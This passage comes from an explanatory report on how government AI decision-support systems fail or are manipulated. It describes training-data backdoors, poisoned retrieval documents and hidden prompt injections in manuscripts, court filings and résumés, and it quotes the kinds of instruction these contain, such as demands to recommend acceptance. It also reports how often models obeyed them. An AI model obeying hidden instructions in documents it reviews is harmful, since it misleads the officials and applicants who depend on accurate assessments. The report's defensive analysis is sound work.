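Agencies need not keep every formula secret. Publication let the Dutch inspectors check the probation service's program against OxRec's formulas. It also carries little risk when the inputs are things people cannot easily change, such as their age or past convictions. A leak does the most damage when the formula relies on unchecked information that applicants report themselves. In the housing example, the warehouse worker could not have used the trick because her wages came from her employer's payroll file.

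### Has a breach distorted a government evaluation?

There seems to be no well-documented public case in which an outsider broke into an AI decision-support system and changed scores or summaries that a government agency then acted on. There is better evidence for the individual steps, since intruders have gained the ability to write to government servers, and attackers have distributed software that changes data while people are using it.

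The closest precedent involved an ordinary database rather than an AI system. In 2017 Konrads Voits broke into the computer system of the Washtenaw County jail in Michigan and altered a prisoner's record to get him released early. A government decision depended on that record, so the threat is real, but county staff discovered the intrusion and no prisoner left early. Voits pleaded guilty.

The lack of cases could mean that such attacks are rare. Most criminals want money or information, which they can get more directly by stealing records or locking an agency out of its computers than by changing someone's risk score. To change a score without attracting attention, an intruder also has to understand how the agency uses it.

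Successful cases of tampering would be hard to find. The altered output would look normal, the intruder might have edited the log, and an agency that investigates a breach may check only what data was taken. McKinsey's public statement about Lilli dealt with access to client data. Services Australia learned about its intruder through an email from the company that had created it, but a criminal would not have notified the agency.

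The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that breaches have not distorted results. The evidence for accidental failures, such as the OxRec faults and the child benefit suspensions, is much stronger. Unless there are signs of a break-in, an unexplained wrong score is more likely to come from a coding error or a bad record than from a breach.

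## How can outsiders corrupt inputs without breaking in?

An applicant can change what is in an agency's files by uploading a document, without the stolen password or software flaw an intruder would need. Agencies have to accept material from people with a stake in the result. Claimants send payslips, companies send bids, litigants file evidence, and in many countries anyone may comment on a proposed regulation.

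People have always lied in what they submit to agencies, sometimes on a large scale. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about American internet rules were fake. A forged payslip can deceive both officials and software, but an official can expose it by calling the employer. An outsider can also write a document that affects only the software. An official who reads it may see nothing wrong, and it may also affect other people's cases.

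Data poisoning means planting material in training data, or in documents a system later looks up, to change a model's output. In prompt injection, a language model treats text inside a document as an instruction.

| Route | What the outsider must control | When the effect appears | Why an accuracy test may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Some of the texts or past cases from which a model learns | After the next training run, and sometimes only when a certain phrase occurs | The test cases do not contain the phrase, or they carry the same false labels |
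| Poisoned retrieved documents | A document in the collection that the software searches | When someone asks a question that brings up the document | The testers ask about other subjects |
| Prompt injection | The file that the outsider submits | As soon as the model reads the file | The test files come from people who are not trying to cheat |

### Training data and the 250-document study

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could publish text that plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier research assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

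Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights a model learns), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each one began with an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some variations in the amount of text.

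The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as random words. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although they made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

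The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments. In one, the researchers taught a half-trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model with examples of a task. The number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning is closer to what an agency might do, because few agencies will train a language model from scratch but some will fine-tune one on their own files.

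The study does not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial model favour one company's bids. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more documents. Commercial models can be much larger than 13 billion parameters, and companies train them further before selling them. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives that training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

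The study does show that a large amount of clean text does not by itself protect a model. Ordinary tests offer little protection either, because the fine-tuned models with a backdoor scored about as well on standard benchmarks as those without one. An agency could run 5,000 old claims through such a model and find nothing wrong, because none would contain the trigger.

Simpler systems can learn from poisoned data without any trigger. Suppose the housing agency retrains a fraud model every year on old claims and labels every unchallenged claim as honest. If a group of landlords has got 300 false claims past the investigators, the model learns to treat similar claims as safe. When the agency tests the model on other claims from the same records, its accuracy looks excellent because more of the group's false claims are labeled honest there too.

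### Planted documents that the software looks up

If an assistant retrieves documents to help it answer, an outsider can corrupt its answers without waiting for a training run. The outsider has to get a document into the material the assistant searches, which is easy if that material includes public comments, case evidence or the web. The software must then select the planted passage, and the model must rely on it.

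In *PoisonedRAG*, presented at a security conference in 2025, Wei Zou and colleagues measured how often planted text makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer. They planted five passages per target question in collections of up to millions of texts. Models that drew on these collections, including GPT-4, gave the chosen answer about 90% of the time. The researchers also tested several defences, such as rewording the question and filtering out text with unusual perplexity (a measure of how predictable the wording is), and found them insufficient.

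That rate applies to short factual questions that the attacker knows in advance, such as "How long does a claimant have to appeal?", but not to a request to summarise one person's file. The models tested are also old by now. An assistant that searches only the agency's own manuals is not exposed unless someone gets a document into them.

If one planted passage spoiled one answer, a test of 1,000 questions would still show 99.9% accuracy. The test would not detect the error if it didn't include that question.

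Companies already try something similar on commercial assistants that remember earlier conversations. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* reports that Microsoft found 31 companies placing hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button produced a summary, but the prompt also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 versions of such prompts in 60 days. These figures count attempts and do not show how often the assistants' later recommendations changed.

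### Instructions hidden in scientific manuscripts

When a model assesses a document, a program typically combines the agency's instructions and the applicant's text into one prompt. An applicant can therefore add an instruction by writing it into the document, without needing to change the system prompt the way an intruder would. The applicant can also hide the instruction from officials, for example by using white text on a white page. Software that extracts text from a file usually ignores its colour, so the model still receives the hidden words.

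The best-documented example comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers now ask a language model to help, often against the rules. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions to these models in papers they had posted online. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes a search for more, which brought the total to 18 papers.

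Ten of them asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the whole review, listing four strengths to praise and some trivial weaknesses to mention, such as the formatting of figures. An editor would probably find such a review more convincing than pure praise because it appears to weigh the paper's faults.

Some authors admitted that this was inappropriate. Others defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the ban on AI. Lin rejects that defence because a real trap would ask for something that does not benefit the author, such as a review of a different paper. Lin seems right, since all 18 prompts served their authors.

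Eighteen is a minimum, because authors could have removed the hidden text before posting a paper publicly, and conference submissions are often not public. There is no evidence that any of the 18 was accepted because of a hidden instruction.

Conference organisers have since used hidden prompts on real reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the prompts exposed hundreds of reviewers who misused language models for one large machine-learning conference. Models therefore follow hidden text in real reviewing as well as in experiments. The count does not give a success rate, because the organisers could not see how many other reviewers had used a model that ignored the prompt.

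### How often do hidden instructions work?

How often hidden text works varies widely between experiments, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, used one urology paper and three deliberately flawed versions of it. Three small, older models never recommended acceptance without hidden text and almost always did with it. Telling the models to review strictly did not help with two of them.

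The hidden text also reduced how often the models identified all the planted flaws in the methods section, from 56% to 26%. An official who ignored the model's recommendation and read only its list of concerns would still have been misled.

*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models available in 2025 on 180 medical manuscripts. After each model had recommended acceptance or rejection, the researchers hid text in the manuscript telling it to recommend the opposite. The models reversed 84% of their recommendations. They still reversed 77% when the user's request told them to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript, and the researchers concluded that warnings do not meaningfully help.

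That conclusion may not apply to applicants who want a favourable decision. The models had accepted most manuscripts at first, so most of the hidden instructions asked for rejection. Splitting the published results by direction gives a different picture:

| Hidden instruction | Reversed without a warning | Reversed with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a paper the model had accepted | 550 of 643 (86%) | 522 of 643 (81%) |
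| Accept a paper the model had rejected | 58 of 77 (75%) | 31 of 77 (40%) |

The warning almost halved the success of instructions to accept. The second row has only 77 cases, 32 of them from a single model, Claude Opus 4, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even a 40% success rate would be far too high for an agency that pays benefits. The first row matters when someone can submit material about a rival, such as an objection to another company's bid.

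Some models flagged the hidden instruction but still followed it. With the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts, yet it reversed its recommendation on 179 of the 180. An agency whose program read only the recommendation would have missed the model's reports of hidden text.

Newer models vary widely in how easily hidden instructions sway them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 machine-learning papers. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, a hidden instruction raised the score to 8 or more for roughly two thirds with Gemini 3 Flash, but for fewer than 2% with GPT-5.4. This is partly because GPT-5.4 rarely gives any paper an 8. But it raised its score for only 7% to 13% of the papers, depending on the conference, compared with about 74% for Gemini 3 Flash, so it does seem more resistant.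 The researchers tested one method of hiding text and no defences.

Success rates also depend on how favorably a model rates papers without hidden instructions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that simple hidden instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many of the models already accepted more than 95% of papers without them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers who later tested the 12 models, found that a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points. A small average change can still include large changes for a few weak papers, whose authors have the most to gain.

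The studies differ on which part of a document is the most dangerous. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, and instructions near the beginning had the most influence. Li and colleagues found that text at the end influenced Gemini 3 Flash the most, so a filter that checks only the first page would not be enough.

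All these experiments simulate peer review of scientific papers, where the model makes an open-ended judgement. In the housing example, a formula calculates the warehouse worker's score from her employer's payroll file, so nothing written in her application can change it. A model's summary of her case is much more vulnerable to manipulation through the application's text.

### Courts, grants, contracts and job applications

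Public bodies have caught a few attempts. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, found that two lawyers had hidden text in a filing instructing any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, the court's AI system, Galileu, detected the passage and kept it from reaching the model. The lawyers were fined about $16,000, a tenth of the sum at stake.

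The lawyers may have been targeting opposing counsel, who would normally contest the petition, as well as the court. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, points out that the other side's lawyers are the people most likely to run a filing through AI.

In July 2026, a man representing himself in Connecticut hid white text in a court filing, telling any AI reviewer to agree with him. The judge noticed it on a printout. The state's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect, but the judge punished the attempt by requiring the man to file on paper and in person.

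Both attempts failed, and we know about them because someone saw the text. Successful attempts would be harder to find, as with tampering by intruders.

There seems to be no documented case of hidden instructions changing a benefit decision, a research grant or a government contract. But agencies may be exposed without knowing it. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that American officials may be using generative AI to summarise and compare bids without their agency's approval. Erasmus Magazine's *NWO bans secret AI prompts in grant applications* reports that the Dutch research funder NWO has banned hidden prompts even though its reviewers are not allowed to use AI. A spokesperson said NWO could not rule out an external reviewer using it anyway.

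Job applications give some idea of how common hidden text is. Mondaq's *AI Prompt Injections* describes a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden material. More than 90% of these had false data, such as invented skills or a copied job description, but no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss most of them.

### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

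The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is pessimistic about prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into an ordinary form, such as a search box, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

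A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from everything in the prompt, whether the agency or the applicant wrote it. Developers can mark the applicant's text as data and train models to prioritize the agency's instructions, but these methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix the problem the way it was fixed for databases. He writes that if an agency cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do without a language model for that task.

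Defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text may stop known attacks but fail once an attacker studies them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They defeated most of them more than 90% of the time, although the reported success rates for attackers had been near zero in the majority of the original tests.

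Other researchers accept that the model can be fooled and try to limit what it can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system built by Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the untrusted documents but cannot take any action. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any use that the rules forbid. The system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

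This design can stop a hidden instruction from sending a payment to the wrong account, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot guarantee an accurate summary. For example, a hidden sentence could make the model leave an unpaid debt out of a summary an official requested, without any forbidden action taking place.

The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and David C also recommends designs of this kind. Agencies can reliably limit what a model does but, on present evidence, cannot get the same assurance about what it writes. This is the greater problem for a decision-support system, because the official receives only a summary or a recommendation.

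### Limiting the damage

An agency can remove much hidden text without having to recognise an attack. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text that software reads from a picture of the page. A difference suggests something is hidden. The agency can also give the model only the text from the picture, so that it reads roughly what an official would see. This does not stop instructions written in plain sight, and the software may misread a number on a poor scan.

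Restricting the model's answers also helps. Suppose the housing agency asks the model to extract only the monthly rent from a tenancy agreement, and ordinary code rejects anything except a number. A hidden sentence such as "approve this claim" then cannot reach the decision. Hidden text could still make the model report the wrong rent, but the agency can check the number against the landlord's bank records or by phone.

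*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) recommends processing each untrusted document separately, restricting what each answer can contain, and combining only those answers. If a model reads ten bids in one prompt, an instruction in one bid can lower the marks of the other nine. If it reads each bid separately, a company can corrupt only the assessment of its own bid.

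A model that reads someone's material should have no more permissions than that person, a rule David C passes on from a discussion between two programmers. A claimant cannot approve her own claim or open her neighbour's file, so a model reading her documents should not be able to do either.

An agency that uses retrieval can keep its official manuals separate from material that outsiders submit, and answer questions about the rules only from the manuals. It should also record which passages the model received for each answer. If staff later find a planted document, they can delete it and list every answer that used it. Poisoned training data is harder to undo, because deleting the document does not change a model that has learned from it. The agency would have to go back to an earlier model or train a new one, which it can do only if it has kept the old version and a record of where its training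 data came from.

An agency that finds hidden text should also be careful about punishing the applicant. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* notes that some job seekers may have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text. A benefit claimant could do the same or receive such a file from an adviser. If the software automatically rejected every claim containing hidden text, an eligible person could lose a payment because of words she had never seen.

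## Which checks catch a fault before results are used?

An agency can find many of these faults before any official relies on an output. Every check for them compares two things, such as a score with a published answer, or the number of records sent with the number received. A check therefore misses any fault that affects both in the same way.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs the system on cases whose correct output is already established. Suppose a hypothetical risk tool gives points for a person's characteristics and turns the points into a probability of reoffending with one of two formulas:

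detained: risk = 30% + 2% × points

never detained: risk = 15% + 2% × points

The worked examples in the developers' manual include two invented 24-year-olds who are employed and have one earlier conviction and no drug use, which gives each of them 10 points. They differ only in that one has been detained.

| Test person | Published score | Correct program | Formulas swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained, 10 points | 50% | 50% | 35% |
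| Never detained, 10 points | 35% | 35% | 50% |

A program with the formulas swapped fails this test on the first run. The test takes minutes and would have exposed the swapped OxRec formulas before the Dutch probation service scored anyone. It needs both people, because a program that applied the detained formula to everyone would pass if it were tested only on the detained person.

The expected scores have to come from outside the program. If a programmer runs the new program and saves its scores as the expected ones, later tests will detect changes to those scores but not errors that were there from the start.

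Checking only two people's scores also leaves most of the program untested. Neither person uses drugs, so if drug use should add 5 points and the program adds only 3, both scores will still be correct. A third person, identical to the first except for drug use, should score 60% but would get 56%. Changing one answer at a time checks every parameter in a simple points formula. With thirteen yes-or-no questions, this takes fourteen people who have been detained. Two more who have not been detained are needed to check the constant and the multiplier in the other formula. A few more cases should sit exactly on a boundary, because programmers easily confuse "above 60" with "60 or above".

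Even this larger set misses a wrong input definition. Suppose the manual counts any time in custody as detention, but the help text on the officer's screen mentions only prison sentences. An officer enters a man who spent three months in custody awaiting trial as "never detained", and he scores 35% instead of 50%. The known-answer test still passes, because the tester types in "detained" and never has to interpret a custody record.

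Two correct summaries from a language model may have almost no sentences in common, so the tester can check for a particular fact instead of matching the wording. A test contract that first mentions intensive care on page 30 would have exposed the 10,000-character limit in the Veterans Affairs tool. The answers also vary from run to run, so the tester has to repeat each case several times.

### A second program

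If nobody has published worked examples, an agency can ask a second team to write its own program from the same specification, then compare the two programs' results on thousands of cases. The Dutch inspectors did something similar when they recalculated every possible OxRec score. For a points formula, the second program can be a spreadsheet that takes an afternoon to build. Nobody could rebuild a large language model this way, but ordinary code can check the figures in its answers against a database.

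If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree. If the specification contains the wrong parameter, both teams will copy it. Programmers also tend to make mistakes in the same places. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million test cases, multiple versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated.

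ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security centre, suggests a related method for models that learn from data: training several models on different datasets, or on different parts of one dataset, and comparing them. If somebody has corrupted some of the data, the models trained on it may give noticeably different answers from the others. The centre acknowledges that this may cost too much for lower-risk systems.

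### Limits and record counts

Software can compare each incoming value with a permitted range and set aside anything outside it. This catches an age of 430 or a negative wage, but not the warehouse worker's lost pay period, because $400 is a believable monthly wage. A limit on the calculated ratio of rent to income would not help either. Her ratio of 1.88 is unusual, but the agency is looking for unusual ratios, so the limit would hold back the cases it wants to investigate.

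A rule that the pay period must not be blank would work. The agency and the office that supplies the payroll file can agree on the name, type and unit of every field in what engineers call a data contract, and software can reject any file that breaks it. Eshun and colleagues blame the lack of enforced contracts for the damage done when a source renames or drops a column, often without notice. The contract has to include units because they can rarely be inferred from a number alone. A distance of 60 miles is about 97 kilometres, and a check that rejects values above 500 would accept either number.

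Reconciliation compares totals on both sides of a transfer. For example, a payroll office might send 10,000 records with wages totaling $6.2 million, and the agency would check both figures against the records it receives.

| What happened in transfer | Records received | Total of the wage field | Blank pay periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | $6.2 million | 0 |
| The last 600 records were cut off | 9,400 | Lower | 0 |
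| One person's record replaced another's | 10,000 | Usually different | 0 |
| The pay-period field was dropped | 10,000 | $6.2 million | 10,000 |

Counting records would have revealed the missing COVID-19 cases in England as soon as the first sheet filled up, but it would have missed the lost pay period, so the agency should also count the blanks in each field. None of these totals can show that the source itself is incomplete. For example, HMRC could have received every travel record the Home Office held on a family and still have had no record of the family's return by ferry.

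### Testing the whole pipeline

Each check above covers one step. To test the steps together, staff can add an invented person to the source records and compare the result on the official's screen with the correct one. If the housing agency adds a fictional tenant with a weekly wage to the payroll file, the screen should show 27, but after the faulty update it shows 85. For the risk tool, the test would start with a custody record and have an officer fill in the form, so the tester might notice the misleading help text.

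A test with invented people covers only the situations that staff thought to include. Testing a fictional family that flew to France and returned by ferry would have revealed that HMRC's matching flagged residents, but only if someone had thought of that route. Staff also need to mark the invented people clearly so that the agency does not pay them or count them in its statistics. They should repeat the test whenever any office along the pipeline updates its software.

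### Live cases without effect, then a small share

Real cases contain combinations that no tester would invent, so an agency can test a new version by having it score live cases while officials see only the old version's results. Suppose the housing agency runs its updated copying program this way on 10,000 claims. The old version flags 200 of them and the new one flags 2,900. Staff check some of the claims on which the two versions disagree, notice that every tenant is paid weekly, and find the missing field before anyone has lost a payment.

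The trial is less informative if both versions contain the same fault, for instance because the programmers copied the old formula into the new program. An agency with no earlier system has to compare the scores with officials' own decisions, and a disagreement may mean the official was wrong. A trial whose results are not used also cannot reveal problems with letters and forms, because claimants do not receive any.

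After that, the agency can release the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of cases and compare them with the rest. The share must be large enough that it is likely to include an affected case. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a release of 500 cases has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of including at least one. With 3,000 cases the chance is 95%, but someone still has to notice that the result is wrong.

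A small release suits decisions that an agency can easily reverse, because the people in the first group bear the consequences of any fault. Its results predict those of the full release only if the agency changes nothing in between. In HMRC's child benefit pilot, a payroll check cleared hundreds of families, but in the full rollout HMRC postponed that check until after payments had stopped.

Security agencies also recommend a gradual start for AI agents. In April 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. It advises organisations to begin with lower-risk tasks, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). That limits the harm from early mistakes. But six months of summarising meeting notes without trouble does not show that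 an agent can read a benefit claim, so a public agency would have to repeat its tests for each new task.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code called a hash. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash. An agency can record the hash of the model file it has tested, recalculate it before each run and stop if the two differ. The same method works for a dataset, a file of thresholds or a system prompt. However, an agency that uses a finished product can hash only its own instructions, not the ones the provider keeps hidden.

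An intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace its recorded hash. A digital signature guards against this. The publisher uses a secret key to turn the file's hash into a signature, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly with other American agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends both. The original data should carry a signature, and each person who later changes the data should sign the new version. If a training database fails its check, staff should stop the training and search the whole database for changes. The guidance is voluntary, and *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement from CISA, the American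 civilian cyber security agency, only encourages federal agencies to review it.

The guidance describes two attacks, only one of which a hash can catch. That attack targets some public training datasets that list web addresses, while the pictures or texts stay on other people's websites. When a website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the address and put something else there. Buying enough addresses to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher recorded a hash for every item, the user's software will detect the replacement and discard it.

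The other attack exploits the copies of Wikipedia that its operators publish twice a month. An attacker who knows the schedule can insert false text shortly before a copy is made, so that volunteers have no time to remove it. One analysis estimated that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash check won't catch this attack, because the published copy already contains the false text and every download will match its hash.

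A hash can show that a file has changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that the original file was correct. If the Dutch probation service had digitally signed its OxRec program in 2018, the swapped formulas would have passed every signature check until 2025.

ASD's ACSC warns in its advice on AI supply chains that hashes and signatures cannot detect changes made before publication. It first issued the advice in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. The summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), lists new sections on quarantining outside data until staff have tested it and on testing whether models behave as expected. The centre also recommends keeping a register of the model versions that an organisation has tested and approved.

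ASD's ACSC points out that comparing a system's output with reference data is useless if someone has also tampered with the reference data. An intruder can make a known-answer test pass by changing both the risk formula and the list of expected scores. The agency should store that list where an intruder in the system under test cannot reach it.

The 2025 guidance suggests adding clean training data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them, but this may achieve little, given later experiments by Souly and colleagues.

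### Searching for damaging gaps in data

An agency that trains its own model can also test how much bad data the model can tolerate. Real gaps in data are rarely random, though testers often simulate them by deleting values at random. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*. For 91% of the columns with gaps, they could predict very accurately from the other columns which values would be missing.

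SAVAGE is a program that searches for the pattern of errors in training data that most worsens a model's predictions. It selects a group of people who share one characteristic and damages a limited share of their training records by deleting values, reversing recorded outcomes or leaving people out. It then retrains the model and measures how much worse the predictions have become. It keeps the groups for which the predictions worsened most, narrows them with a second characteristic, and continues until the predictions stop getting worse.

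The researchers used seven datasets with between 442 and 3.2 million rows, on subjects including income, mortgages, diabetes and police stops. They compared SAVAGE with patterns that other researchers had designed by hand, using data on 905 Indian patients. They measured the model's F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect model.

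| Limit on rows with missing values | Hand-designed pattern | Pattern found by SAVAGE |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The worst pattern removed values for patients who had diabetes but no family history of it and no more than two pregnancies. In the hand-designed patterns, missing values did not depend on whether the patient had diabetes. The equivalent in a fraud model would be records missing mainly for people who committed fraud, which seems plausible.

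Software that repairs data before training gave limited protection. On a dataset of employees who resigned, SAVAGE could leave out or mislabel up to 25% of the records. Either kind of damage pushed the AUC below 0.45 with every repair method tested, so the model ranked people worse than chance.

SAVAGE, which Zhu and colleagues built, creates damage in data and does not check whether an agency's records already contain it, so it is not a detector and has no false-alarm rate. Its search can also turn up patterns that would rarely occur in practice, and someone who knows the records has to rule those out. The results are most useful as a list of gaps to look for. They apply to models that learn from past cases, and most of the experiments damaged only the training data, which a fixed formula such as the housing agency's does not have.

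### Searching for faults in code

Other tools inspect the code. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (Meijer, Ohl and colleagues, 2026) introduces dille, a tool for programs that train a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote on each case. Without running the program, dille checks its code against 46 rules for using random forests correctly.

A program that turns answers into numbers should keep the numbering it used for the training file. If that file contains both "no" and "yes", the program may number them 0 and 1. If the programmer lets it start numbering again on a later file in which everyone answered "yes", then "yes" becomes 0. The program doesn't crash, but the model treats every "yes" as "no".

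The researchers collected 7,235 programs from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and obtained the datasets for 570 of them. The tool could analyse 451 of these and reported 595 faults. Of those faults, 435 were a missing random seed, the starting number that lets someone repeat the training and get the same model. Omitting it makes a result hard to reproduce but does not make it wrong. The other 160 faults were in 81 programs, or 18% of those analysed. When the tool checked the larger collection without any data, it found faults other than a missing seed in about 10% of the programs.

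Two reviewers examined 37 of the reports by hand to measure false alarms. They judged 29 correct and 2 wrong, and reached no firm verdict on the other 6. The researchers give the precision, the share of reports that are correct, as 91%, although 29 out of 31 is 94%. Both false alarms were reports that the program had prepared data differently for training and for use, as in the "yes" and "no" example. Only 60% of the reports of that type were correct. These percentages are rough because there were so few cases.

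Meijer and colleagues did not measure how many faults the tool missed. Competition entries may also differ from an agency's software, which more people usually review. The tool would not have found the OxRec swap, because using one valid formula instead of another does not break any general programming rule.

But it usually finishes within a second, so programmers can run it after every change. It also found 591 of the 595 faults using only summary statistics about the data, so an outside reviewer could use it without seeing confidential records. An older tool, MLScent, reported 11,230 possible problems, many of them matters of style. The researchers filtered these down to six that might have overlapped with dille's findings, but none did. A programmer reading thousands of minor warnings could easily overlook a serious one.

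### Matching checks to faults

| Fault | Check most likely to catch it | How the fault can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas or a wrong parameter | Known-answer test; second program | No test person has the characteristic, or the specification is wrong |
| Wrong definition of an input | Whole-pipeline test that starts from raw records | The tester misreads the definition in the same way |
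| Missing unit or blank field | Required fields; count of blanks | The source supplies a wrong value instead of a blank |
| Records lost in transfer | Reconciliation of record counts | The source never had the records |
| Field changes meaning at the source | Whole-pipeline test after every update; trial without effect | Nobody reports the update |
| Document cut short before a language model reads it | Known-answer test with the decisive fact near the end | All test documents are short |
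| File, model or prompt changed after approval | Hash or signature | The intruder also controls the recorded hash or the secret key |
| Data prepared differently for training and for use | Code-checking tool such as dille | The tool has no rule for this kind of model |
| Harmful pattern of gaps in training data | SAVAGE shows which patterns would do damage | Nobody checks whether the real data contain them |
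| Intermittent fault in a chip or a provider's software | Release to a small share of cases, if the fault is frequent enough | The fault is rare or looks like normal variation |
| Believable but false record about one person | None of these | Needs a second source, such as a payslip |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | None of these | No test case contains the trigger |
| Fault that first appears after release | None of these, unless the agency repeats them | Needs monitoring while the system is in use |
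| Correctly programmed score that predicts poorly | None of these | Needs a comparison with actual outcomes |

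## What does live monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

To find faults that start after release, an agency has to keep measuring the system while officials use it. It can use five kinds of signal, and those that arrive first are the least informative about whether the decisions are right.

| Signal | Example at the invented housing agency | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
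| System health | Response times, error messages, claims processed per hour | Within minutes | Any wrong score that arrives on time |
| Input quality | Number of blank pay periods, age of the payroll file | Same day | A believable wrong value |
| Output distribution | Share of claims that score above 60 | Days or weeks | Errors that cancel out, and faults older than the comparison |
| Overrides and appeals | Flags that investigators reject, objections from claimants | Weeks or months | Errors that people cannot recognise or that benefit them |
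| True outcomes | Whether a tenant really had undeclared income | Months or years, or never | Cases that nobody investigated |

Companies seem to rely mostly on monitoring their models' predictions. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who build, run or manage such systems. Participants in six of the seven sessions tracked the distribution of their model's predictions, but participants in only four tracked what happened afterwards. Bad or missing data was the most common kind of fault and came up in six sessions.

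The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts. The six organisations were in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, so a benefits office may work differently. The study also relies on what participants said in sessions of about an hour, and the researchers did not inspect any dashboards, alert settings or incident records.

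Measures of system health occasionally reveal a data fault by chance. One team received an alert that its model was handling far fewer requests than usual, and found that one input was arriving empty. Another team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data, because the other three quarters passed through normally.

Finding the cause can take much longer than noticing the change. At one company, a changed setting in a data import led to more false positives several steps later, and the team took two weeks to trace the cause. The team had recorded every version of its settings, but nobody had linked those records to the monitoring charts. If the housing agency marked each software update on a chart of daily flags, staff would see that the flags rose straight after the copying program changed.

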